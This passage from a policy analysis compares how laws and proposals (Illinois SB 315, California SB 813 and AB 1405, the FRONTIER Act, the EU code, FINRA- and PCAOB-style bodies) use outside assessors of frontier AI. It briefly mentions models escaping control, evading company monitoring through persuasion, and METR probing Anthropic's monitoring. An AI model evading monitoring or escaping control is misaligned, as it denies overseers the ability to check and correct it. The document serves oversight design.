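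New York's formula produces figures that researchers can compare, but it measures something narrow and does not define an acceptable result. The DSA requires auditors to judge questions that matter more to the public, but it gives them much less help in doing so.

### Bad audits and bad laws

Even excellent auditors would not have prevented many of the failures in New York. An auditor cannot examine a tool if the employer decides the law does not cover it, and cannot make a client publish the result. The lawmakers also limited the audits to race and sex, and the department's rules use the median score even when employers set a different cut-off.

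Auditors were responsible for other failures. Some invented scores at random, reported figures that contradicted each other or declared that a tool had passed when they knew the race and sex of very few applicants, though no rule required them to. Enforcement also failed, because the department missed most of the likely problems in the audits it checked. A stricter law would not have helped if officials had read the audits just as carelessly.

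Missing demographic information is harder to classify. Auditors cannot force applicants to state their race, and the law requires only the number of people left out. But a careful auditor could report how much the missing applicants might change the result, as Gerchick and colleagues did. Similarly, DSA auditors could have tested platforms' algorithms more deeply without changing the Act, but they could not have agreed on a measure of systemic risk by themselves.

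Some of the proposed remedies are simple. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place in a standard format. They would also require employers to keep old audits online, because some had replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same address. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, however little weight the employer claims to give it.

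A minimum impact ratio would be more contentious. Wright and colleagues suggest that a minimum could improve the law even if the figure were somewhat arbitrary. But employers would have more reason to look for a lenient auditor, and those with low ratios would still fear being sued if they published them. Lawmakers could offer some legal protection to employers that publish promptly and fix the problem, though applicants the tool had already unfairly rejected might find it harder to get compensation.

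## How frontier AI laws use outside assessors

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. The requirement takes effect in 2028. In September California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to hire them, and Virginia ordered a study. Congress is considering bills that would go further.

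The new laws build on two that mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. Neither state requires an outside audit, but DLA Piper (2026) considers their laws otherwise very similar to Illinois's.

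The Illinois rules come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduce the two California laws. The main federal comparison is the 22 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It contains two separate kinds of outside review: a compliance audit and an assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government.

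| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Law; IVO criteria due by 2028, auditor registry by 2029 | Bill | Bill |
| Companies covered | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | None has to hire an assessor | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
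| Assessor | Any competent third party the developer chooses | A registered auditor; IVO status is optional | Any competent third party the developer chooses | A licensed IVO the developer chooses |
| Criteria | The act's duties, including following the developer's own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | The developer's own framework | Whether safeguards are good enough for the benefits to outweigh the catastrophic risk |
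| Frequency | Yearly | No schedule | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Readers | The public and state officials, with redactions | The company | The public, with redactions; a Commerce Department official gets the full text | The same official and the developer at the same time; the public, with redactions |
| After a bad result | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the company broke the act | No set consequence for the company | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | The developer must respond within 14 days; the government can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

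### Which companies the rules cover

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, both define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Both also use a financial test to separate large developers from small ones, but Illinois counts only revenue, while the federal bill takes spending on AI into account. A start-up that has earned $200 million over three years and spent $3 billion on AI would need a yearly audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. A company that earned $600 million last year but has spent only $800 million on AI in three years would need one in Illinois but not under the federal bill.

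Both also address a problem with New York City's hiring law, which was hard to study because nobody knew how many employers needed an audit. From January 2027, large frontier developers in Illinois must register with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of them. Anyone can then check which companies on the list have published an audit. A developer that fails to register risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is small for a company of this size, though an unregistered developer this large would be hard to overlook.

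The federal thresholds could become outdated. If researchers find ways to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, some dangerous models will fall below the threshold of 10^26 calculations. The July bill lets the government raise the threshold to exclude models that are no longer risky, but not lower it.

### Who may do the assessing

An Illinois developer chooses and pays its own auditor, and no agency has to approve the choice. The auditor has to show competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists.

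Under the act's two independence rules, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. A developer cannot pay a bonus for a clean report, but it can still replace a strict auditor the next year. The act does not define "financial interest". The term presumably covers shares, but it is less clear whether it covers a lucrative consulting contract.

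California's AB 1405 has more detailed rules on independence. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors may not examine systems they helped to design or run, or assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject as an employee of the audited company in the previous 12 months. People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job at the company during the audit. They may take one as soon as it ends, although an earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months.

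Licensed accountants are exempt from these independence rules if they follow their own profession's. California's accountancy board, not the registry, investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicate regulation, but the board's investigators may know little about the AI work they will have to judge.

To register under AB 1405, an auditor pays a fee and submits information about its services, standards and methods. The bill does not set an exam or require the agency to test an auditor's competence. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to correct the violation.

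SB 813 also creates a higher status, the IVO, for some auditors. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must write criteria for recognising auditors who have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable methods. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology well, but they will help write the criteria for auditors who may later assess their employers. Neither California law reserves any audit for IVOs, so the value of the status will initially depend on how customers, courts or later laws treat it.

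Summaries of SB 813 often differ from its final text. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill first had the state's Attorney General choose assessors, and later a new AI standards and safety commission. Legislators then dropped the commission, but GovBuddy still describes it in a summary above the final text, which does not mention it. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* calls the California system "a state licensing process for IVOs", which overstates the requirement, because an auditor only needs to register before working. The Coalition advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills.

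Virginia has not decided whether to license assessors. Its law, HB 797, requires a legislative commission to evaluate the "feasibility and impact" of a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026). The commission must review existing safety standards, methods for testing whether those standards work, other states' practices and the cost. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

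The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a real licence. The July text has a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license assessors, a task that some US proposals would give to CAISI. Applicants must submit a plan covering their tests, staff qualifications and how they will keep their methods up to date. The Under Secretary must find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

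That second condition could be hard to apply. Even METR, which takes no fees for its risk assessments, has social ties to AI companies and uses their models for free. If the Under Secretary disqualified evaluators for such ties, few experienced ones would be left. The bill leaves the details to regulations and requires a yearly report to Congress on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

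An IVO can lose its licence if its methods become obsolete, or if a model it verified turns out to have lacked acceptable safeguards. In the second case, it can defend itself by showing that it reported the problem and that the developer ignored adequate advice on how to fix it, which gives it a reason to report problems in writing.

### What the assessor checks

An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects model weights and how it manages risks from models that only its employees use. The developer writes the framework and chooses its own risk thresholds.

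A developer with a precise framework could therefore be fined for skipping one test, while one with a vague framework could get a clean report after a few superficial tests. This gives developers a reason to promise less, although a vague framework may attract criticism because the company has to publish it.

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given senior staff enough authority to carry out the framework. This could reveal a weakness that a list of framework violations would miss, such as a head of safety who cannot delay a release.

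Access could limit how much the auditor finds. Illinois gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Auditors might persuade a company or a court that "materials" includes a model or an interview, but the wording does not guarantee it. The compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act would also give auditors access to records, personnel and systems. METR found the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring by trying to get past it from inside the company, which an auditor who sees only documents cannot do. The Illinois act also does not require the auditor to test a model, so an audit could satisfy the law without the model tests expected even at AAL-1, the lowest AI Assurance Level.

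In California, a covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably count. An earlier version of SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not. A laboratory that only tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack may therefore not need to register.

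Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to judge whether the framework itself and the company's governance, monitoring and fixes are good enough. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of each. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving certain kinds of help with a weapon, committing a serious crime without human oversight or escaping control.

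This would catch a developer with a vague framework, but the calculation is difficult. Suppose a model brings $1 billion of benefits a year and could cause a disaster costing $50 billion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of disaster is below 2% a year. An IVO would approve the model if it estimated the chance at 1%, but not if it estimated 3%. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability accurately enough to tell 1% from 3%. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that even ordinary AI evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to.

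Weighing benefits also makes the most useful models the easiest to justify. If a model brought $10 billion of benefits a year, the same disaster could have a 20% chance before the risk outweighed the benefits. The people who benefit may not be those who would suffer in the disaster, and the bill's definition does not cover how to weigh one group's gains against the other's losses.

### When the audits happen

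The Illinois act requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of becoming large enough to be covered. The duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who began work that month would have little compliance to examine. The act also sets no deadline for finishing the report, so the first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

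A yearly audit can miss changes made between audits. The invented university's chatbot became unsafe six weeks after the laboratory's report, when the company connected it to a web-search tool. If the same thing happened six weeks after an Illinois audit, the next audit could be more than ten months away. The developer would have to publish a new transparency report if the change was substantial, but no outsider would have to check it.

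The FRONTIER Act handles changes better. An IVO would work with the developer continuously, and if it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after an incident or a major change. The system still depends on whether the IVO can see changes as engineers make them.

The federal assessments might not begin until up to about 18 months after the bill became law, plus the time needed to examine licence applications. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first one with room for a client was licensed. If no qualified IVO had room, the duty to hire one would not begin. This rule avoids making companies hire assessors who do not exist, but a shortage of assessors would delay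 oversight of the companies with the most powerful models.

### Who reads the report

In Illinois the auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain the nature of each redaction as far as it safely can. State officials can ask for the report, but the act entitles them only to a redacted version. The audit rules therefore give officials no clear right to check whether a company has hidden a bad finding as a "trade secret".

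The FRONTIER Act would make it harder to hide findings from the government. An IVO would have to send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording of a finished report before the government saw it. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could ask for the unredacted report and the evidence behind it. State attorneys general who had signed up for the reports could challenge a redaction they thought excessive, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether the bill allowed the redaction. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic had no such appeal process, and most of its best evidence remained secret.

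California's AB 1405 requires auditors to give their report to the company but does not require anyone to publish it. The report must list gaps in the evidence and in the auditor's access. That helps a careful executive, but outsiders will learn about the gaps only if the company shares the report. Auditors must also keep the records behind their findings for ten years, which could help an investigator or a court.

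### What happens after a bad report

The Illinois Attorney General can sue over some of the failures that an audit may reveal, such as a developer's breach of its own framework, but a bad audit is not itself an offence. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. A company might rather pay that than delay a profitable model by a month, although a public finding that it broke its safety promises could drive customers away.

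The act does not require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations. If the auditor recommends better monitoring of internal models and the developer did not commit to it in its framework, the developer can publish the recommendation without acting on it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, each day of a breach would count as a separate violation, so a 30-day breach could cost up to $30 million. After each IVO report, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The developer would then send that opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report.

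Through this procedure, the government would learn within a month whether a developer was ignoring its assessor. The bill fines developers for failing to respond but has no specific fine for an inadequate response, though later regulations could make some fixes compulsory. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then restrict or suspend the model, including its use inside the company. This power is much stronger than a fine, but it is meant for emergencies and would not help with a developer whose safeguards were merely poor.

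### State and federal rules

The Illinois act passed with support from both parties, by 110 votes to none in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed it and both California laws but would prefer a single federal standard. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued that federal rules could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. The companies have an interest in avoiding 50 different audits, but Lehane's point about security is reasonable, because each additional auditor who sees a developer's secrets could leak them.

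BSA, a trade association for software companies, opposed the California laws, arguing that national and international standards were still developing and that California should build on that work rather than create a separate system. To limit duplication, SB 813 does require the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable and to accept suitable reports that auditors wrote for other purposes. In Illinois, a developer can comply by following a federal law if the state's emergency management agency finds that the federal rules are at least roughly as strict and require independent audits.

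Congress might override state laws. According to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), the FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in July with Democratic support. That version would have blocked state laws that imposed new duties on developers concerning audits, transparency or incident reports about frontier risks. It could therefore have replaced the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit took place. For all but the largest developers, the replacement would have been a similar yearly audit with better access.

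The later version, from Democrat Lori Trahan, would leave stronger state laws in place and set no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It also describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. None of the three had become law by early December.

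The White House has so far relied on voluntary arrangements with outside assessors. Companies that joined its September 2026 accord, including Anthropic, promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, with December deadlines for hiring an external auditor. This promise means little until a company says what its auditor will examine, because "an external auditor" could mean a three-week review of documents or a team with a year's access to every model. Since the promise is voluntary, a company that chooses the weaker option faces no fine. MLex reports criticism of the government for keeping secret the details of a separate voluntary testing scheme, which the president promised in a June executive order.

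### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside testing of models more directly than the Illinois act does. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. Companies choose whether to sign the code. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models for each risk of such harm, in addition to running their own tests.

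The code lets a company go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is about as safe as, or safer than, a fully assessed model with respect to a particular risk. The company then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. This saves effort on minor updates, but the company itself makes the comparison, and a small change can sometimes make a model much more dangerous. The second is when the company started looking early and still could not find a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

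The second exception may matter for some time, because experienced evaluators are scarce. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to fund more evaluators through grants and competitions, and to consider expanding government testing. More evaluators would make it harder for a company to claim that it could not find one.

Illinois has no such exception. If every competent auditor is busy in 2028, a developer will break the law unless it persuades one to make room or hires a weaker one. This gives new firms a strong reason to enter the market, but it may lead to poor audits in the first few years. The FRONTIER Act's IVO rule is a middle course, since it would not apply until one assessor is available. Every very large developer would then have a year to find an IVO, even if there was only one.

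### Legal protection for developers

Lawmakers also have to decide how an audit should affect lawsuits. The original version of SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification voluntarily. If a model certified by an approved private body injured somebody, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The injured person could still have won, but only with enough evidence to overturn that presumption.

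Supporters of this approach can point out that it rewards careful companies without forcing anyone to buy an audit. A developer that spends $1 million on an assessment gets legal protection in return, and insurers might charge it less. But injured people usually know very little about how the company built the model, so proving carelessness is already hard. The protection would also make lenient certifiers more valuable, because a poor assessor's certificate would have the same effect in court as a good assessor's until someone exposed the poor assessor.

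Under the final version of SB 813, a court must treat a company's audit as relevant but not conclusive if it follows a standard identified under the law, and the audit creates no presumption. A thorough, recent audit can help a developer, but the injured person's lawyers can argue that it was shallow, out of date or about a different version of the model. Failing to follow one of these standards does not by itself make a company liable. This seems a better balance than a presumption while audit methods are so new, although it gives developers less reason to pay for an audit that no law requires.

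### Legal protection for assessors

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would prevent anyone from suing an IVO over a catastrophe of the kind the bill covers, if the IVO was licensed when it assessed the model that caused it. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The victim would need "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed its obligations and the government's rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct. The exception does not cover property damage, so a company that lost a $2 billion factory could not sue the IVO even if the IVO had lied deliberately.

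There is a good argument for giving assessors some protection from liability. A catastrophe under the bill can cause more than $1 billion of damage. An organisation as small as METR or Apollo could not pay such a claim and might not find an insurer willing to cover it, and its staff might reasonably refuse the work. Increasing a small assessor's liability beyond the amount that would bankrupt it also adds little deterrence.

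But immunity reduces the financial risk of being lenient. In the earlier hypothetical, the assessor expected to lose $2 million in fees by being honest and faced a $10 million penalty if a false report was discovered, so leniency was profitable only if the chance of discovery was below 20%. If $8 million of that penalty were damages to victims, immunity would remove them and leave a $2 million penalty. Leniency would then be profitable unless discovery was certain.

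Most of the deterrence would then have to come from the threat of losing the licence. If losing it cost the assessor another $18 million in fees from other clients, the total penalty would be $20 million, and honesty would be more profitable once the chance of discovery passed 10%. The threat works only if the government is willing to revoke licences, and officials might hesitate because, with only three IVOs on the market, revoking one licence could leave several developers without an assessor. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misleading readers in their reports, but its section on IVOs sets fines only for developers.

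Lawmakers could protect assessors without going this far. They could cap the damages an assessor has to pay, as Germany does for financial auditors, or shield assessors from liability for honest mistakes but not for gross negligence. Assessors could still be held liable under either approach. Illinois's audit rules give auditors no special protection, so the state's ordinary law would determine whether victims could sue one successfully.

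## What a central technical body would do

The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license AI assessors. Officials who license assessors need a way to tell sound methods from poor ones. Several writers would give that work to a central technical body, whose own specialists would set or update assessment methods and oversee the assessors who use them. They disagree about whether it should be public or private, who should pay for it and whether it should test models itself.

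### Six functions

The body's most basic function would be to set minimum methods for testing. It would base its guidance on research, assessors' experience and reports of what went wrong. Manheim and colleagues compare this to the work of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which American accountants ask for guidance when a new accounting problem arises. A laboratory testing the invented chatbot could ask whether it must repeat its 1,000 requests after the company adds web search. The body would reply in writing, and other laboratories could follow the same answer.

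Guidance can consist of principles, such as "test the product as customers use it", or rules, such as "send at least 3,000 randomly chosen requests". Manheim and colleagues want principles backed by some minimum rules, because an assessor can satisfy a principle with a newer and better method. They also warn that a numerical limit can become a target. If safety costs money, a company has a reason to get as close to the limit as it can. But principles are harder to enforce, because an assessor and the body may honestly disagree about whether the work satisfied one.

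The body would also approve assessors and remove bad ones. It would examine each applicant's staff and methods and publish a register of approved assessors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a basic credential in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with separate endorsements for subjects such as biosecurity. Separate endorsements could make removal more practical while assessors are scarce. If a firm's biosecurity tests were careless, the body could withdraw that endorsement and let the firm continue testing for other risks.

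The body would re-check a sample of audits to find careless work. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving a second auditor the same access as the first and comparing their conclusions. In the earlier invented case, leniency was no longer profitable once the chance of discovery passed 20%. Suppose the body re-checks one audit in five and the second team detects nine false reports out of ten. The chance of discovery from re-checking is then 18%, and the existing 5% chance of discovery by other means raises the total to about 22%, barely enough to make leniency unprofitable. Repeating whole audits would be expensive, so the body might repeat only the tests that mattered most to the conclusion.

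A central body could pool findings that confidentiality agreements keep apart. Suppose six assessors each see one case of a model using persuasion to get past a company's monitoring. Each may dismiss it as an oddity, but a body that received all six reports could see the pattern and warn everyone without naming the companies. This works only if assessors report even the faults that companies have already fixed. Manheim and colleagues think they should, because when a company fixes a fault quietly, other developers don't learn about the danger or the remedy.

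Some tests work only if developers have never seen them. A model may also have trained on similar questions, even if it has not seen the exact ones. A central body could write test sets, keep them secret and let approved assessors run them in a secure facility. Small assessors would benefit most, since they may not be able to afford protected computers or staff with security clearances.

But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Nguyen is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. The three want disclosure rules from the first day. The public would see unclassified ratings, developers would see confidential findings about their own models, and only people with clearance would see the details of dangerous capabilities.

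Finally, the body would advise lawmakers, who need to know how many competent assessors exist before they require audits. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for this analysis without waiting for a central body. Public reports, issued at least quarterly, would estimate how many audits existing assessors could carry out and measure how often different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

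### Four proposals

Manheim and colleagues propose an *AI audit standards board* that would give guidance but have no power to punish. People who build audit methods and carry out audits would run it, with help from regulators and industry. Working groups would cover particular uses of AI, such as medicine and law enforcement. Regulators could require companies to follow the guidance, as they sometimes do with ISO standards. Manheim and colleagues do not work out who would pay for the board or how to choose its members, and they accept that the board alone would not prevent industry from capturing regulation.

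The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would have more power. It would be a non-profit that could inspect assessors, withdraw their credentials, and fine them or refer them for prosecution after serious violations. A government would give final approval to its standards. As a private employer, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges.

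Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants a body that tests models directly. His July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

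At first, developers could choose whether to submit their models, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers. Third-party auditors would have a supporting role, helping with assessments and new tests.

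Hassabis runs one of the companies that this body would regulate. Some people who endorsed the idea also run such companies, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to Fortune (2026). Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar regulator. Hassabis hoped to have the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body does not appear to have started by early December.

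In Europe, this job could go to a public authority, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and supervises the makers of general-purpose models. Soder and Oueslati (2025) argue in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that the office should accredit and actively oversee outside evaluators, so that developers would trust them with confidential material. They wrote while experts were still drafting the EU's code of practice, and wanted it to require outside assessment unless a four-week search failed to find a qualified assessor. The final code also excuses companies that cannot find an evaluator, but does not create an accreditation scheme.

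| | Audit standards board | Auditor of auditors | Hassabis's standards body | Accrediting AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | None of its own | Can discipline assessors; a government approves its standards | Voluntary at first, then power to keep a model off the US market | Existing powers over developers; accreditation would be new |
| Funding | Not settled | Several sources, to limit any one payer's influence | Mostly industry | Public money, with grants to help assessors grow |
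| Staff | People who develop and perform audits | Specialists on more than government pay | Leading technical experts and a large computing budget | Commission staff |
| Speed | Guidance whenever new questions arise | Stable goals, with methods that change | New tests perhaps every quarter | No timetable proposed |
| Accountability | Open work and wide participation | Several governments can appoint and remove board members | Federal oversight and some independent board members | The Commission, EU courts and the European Parliament |

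The proposals address different problems. An AI audit standards board would help assessors who want to do good work but do not know how. It could not stop others from writing lenient reports to keep clients. The auditor of auditors would address that problem but would have no direct power over a developer that refused access. Hassabis's body would eventually have that power, because a developer that withheld its model could not sell it in the United States.

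### What FINRA's history suggests

According to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier finds a serious argument for delegating to private experts through a body like FINRA, because government has less AI expertise than the companies and makes rules too slowly. But he adds that industries that regulated themselves under outside audit have repeatedly failed in similar ways.

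Hassabis left most of the institutional details open, and *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) fills in many of them. Every developer with a model trained using at least 10^26 calculations would have to join. The body's staff would audit how members choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models that only employees use would also have to pass safety tests. A member could appeal a decision to the body's board, then to a supervising agency built out of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and then to a federal court. If the body was slow to write a rule, the agency could set a deadline and write the rule itself.

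Thomas accepts that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages, such as industry funding and high pay, but doubts that it would, because a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency that could block a model's release from the start. An agency would avoid many of the legal problems of private regulation, but would have less money to recruit from the same small group of experts.

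An industry can gain too much influence over the body that regulates it, as happened with FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). NASD regulated stockbrokers and also owned the Nasdaq stock market. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had not properly enforced some of its rules or investigated possible violations of them, and that traders on Nasdaq had too much influence over its regulatory work. The SEC ordered changes, including more independent members on NASD's governing bodies. Today FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas.

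In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it reverse that majority. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reports that industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, though the audit committee would keep a public majority. FINRA argues that it no longer needs the old safeguard, partly because NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006. The argument has some merit, since the original conflict of interest is gone. But anyone who copies FINRA's board for AI should expect the industry to ask for control later, when the scandal behind the safeguard is no longer recent.

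Government control of self-regulation has also grown. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the SEC's chairman in the 1930s, William O. Douglas, wanted exchanges to lead while the government held its power in reserve. Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975, after self-regulation had left gaps. More recently, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

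The ruling matters for AI because expulsion from FINRA can put a stockbroker out of business, and a failed test could similarly keep a model off the market. A private AI body might therefore need government approval for its most important decisions. In that case, it could still write tests quickly, but it would have to wait for an official's agreement before blocking a release.

### The PCAOB's inspections

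Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron's collapse. Firms that audit listed companies must register with it. It writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work, and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. The SEC appoints its board and approves its standards and budget. Most of its money comes from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers, so an audit firm cannot punish the PCAOB by withholding payment.

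The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms every three years, according to Thomson Reuters. It reviews parts of audits rather than repeating them in full. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms and reviewed more than 800 audits this way (Thomson Reuters, 2025). Its most closely watched figure is the share of those audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The "Big Four" in the table are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

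| Year of inspection | Deficient audits, all inspected firms | Deficient audits, Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | — | 8% |

In a deficient audit, the auditor did not do enough work to justify its opinion, though the company's accounts may still be right. Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so the percentages do not apply to all audits. Thomson Reuters gives 2025 deficiency rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, far above those of the Big Four. AI assessors are mostly much smaller than either firm, though nobody has comparable figures for them.

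It is hard to tell why the rates changed. Inspectors found ten deficient audits out of 64 at PwC in 2024 and six out of 64 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. A difference that small could easily be chance. The fall across the Big Four is probably too large to be chance, but Accounting Today notes that by then the PCAOB had a mostly new board and inspection programme. Auditors may have improved, or inspectors may have become less strict. To find out, someone could ask the old and new inspectors to grade the same files, as Brundage and colleagues propose for AI auditors.

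PCAOB inspections have made deficient audits visible, although such audits are still not rare after more than 20 years. Investors can compare firms, which gives a firm with a poor record a reason to improve. Nobody can compare AI assessors this way. The inspections also became more useful as they became faster, and the 2024 results for the six largest firms were published five months sooner than the previous year's.

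Secret test sets could leak, as the PCAOB's confidential lists of audits due for inspection did. Some PCAOB employees leaked the lists to KPMG, where former colleagues had gone to work, and KPMG staff used them to improve their files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in training exams. A leaked AI test would be equally useful to a developer. The central body would need to limit how many people saw each test, and to replace a test when someone who knew it left for an AI company.

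In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. Supporters wanted to remove duplication, while opponents feared the loss of experienced inspectors. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, so the final law left it out. Congress could try again with an ordinary bill.

### Singapore's pilot

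Singapore took a less forceful approach. In 2023 its Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop ways of testing AI. Several large technology companies, including Google, IBM and Microsoft, joined as leading members. The foundation cannot require anyone to have their AI tested, and it cannot bar an assessor from working.

In February 2025 the foundation and the agency launched a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers examined finished applications, such as tools for hospitals and banks, instead of the underlying models. Each pair had to decide which risks mattered, choose or create suitable tests, and interpret the results.

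The foundation's report drew four main lessons:

- The risks worth testing depend on how people use the application.
- Ready-made test data seldom fits, so testers often have to create their own.
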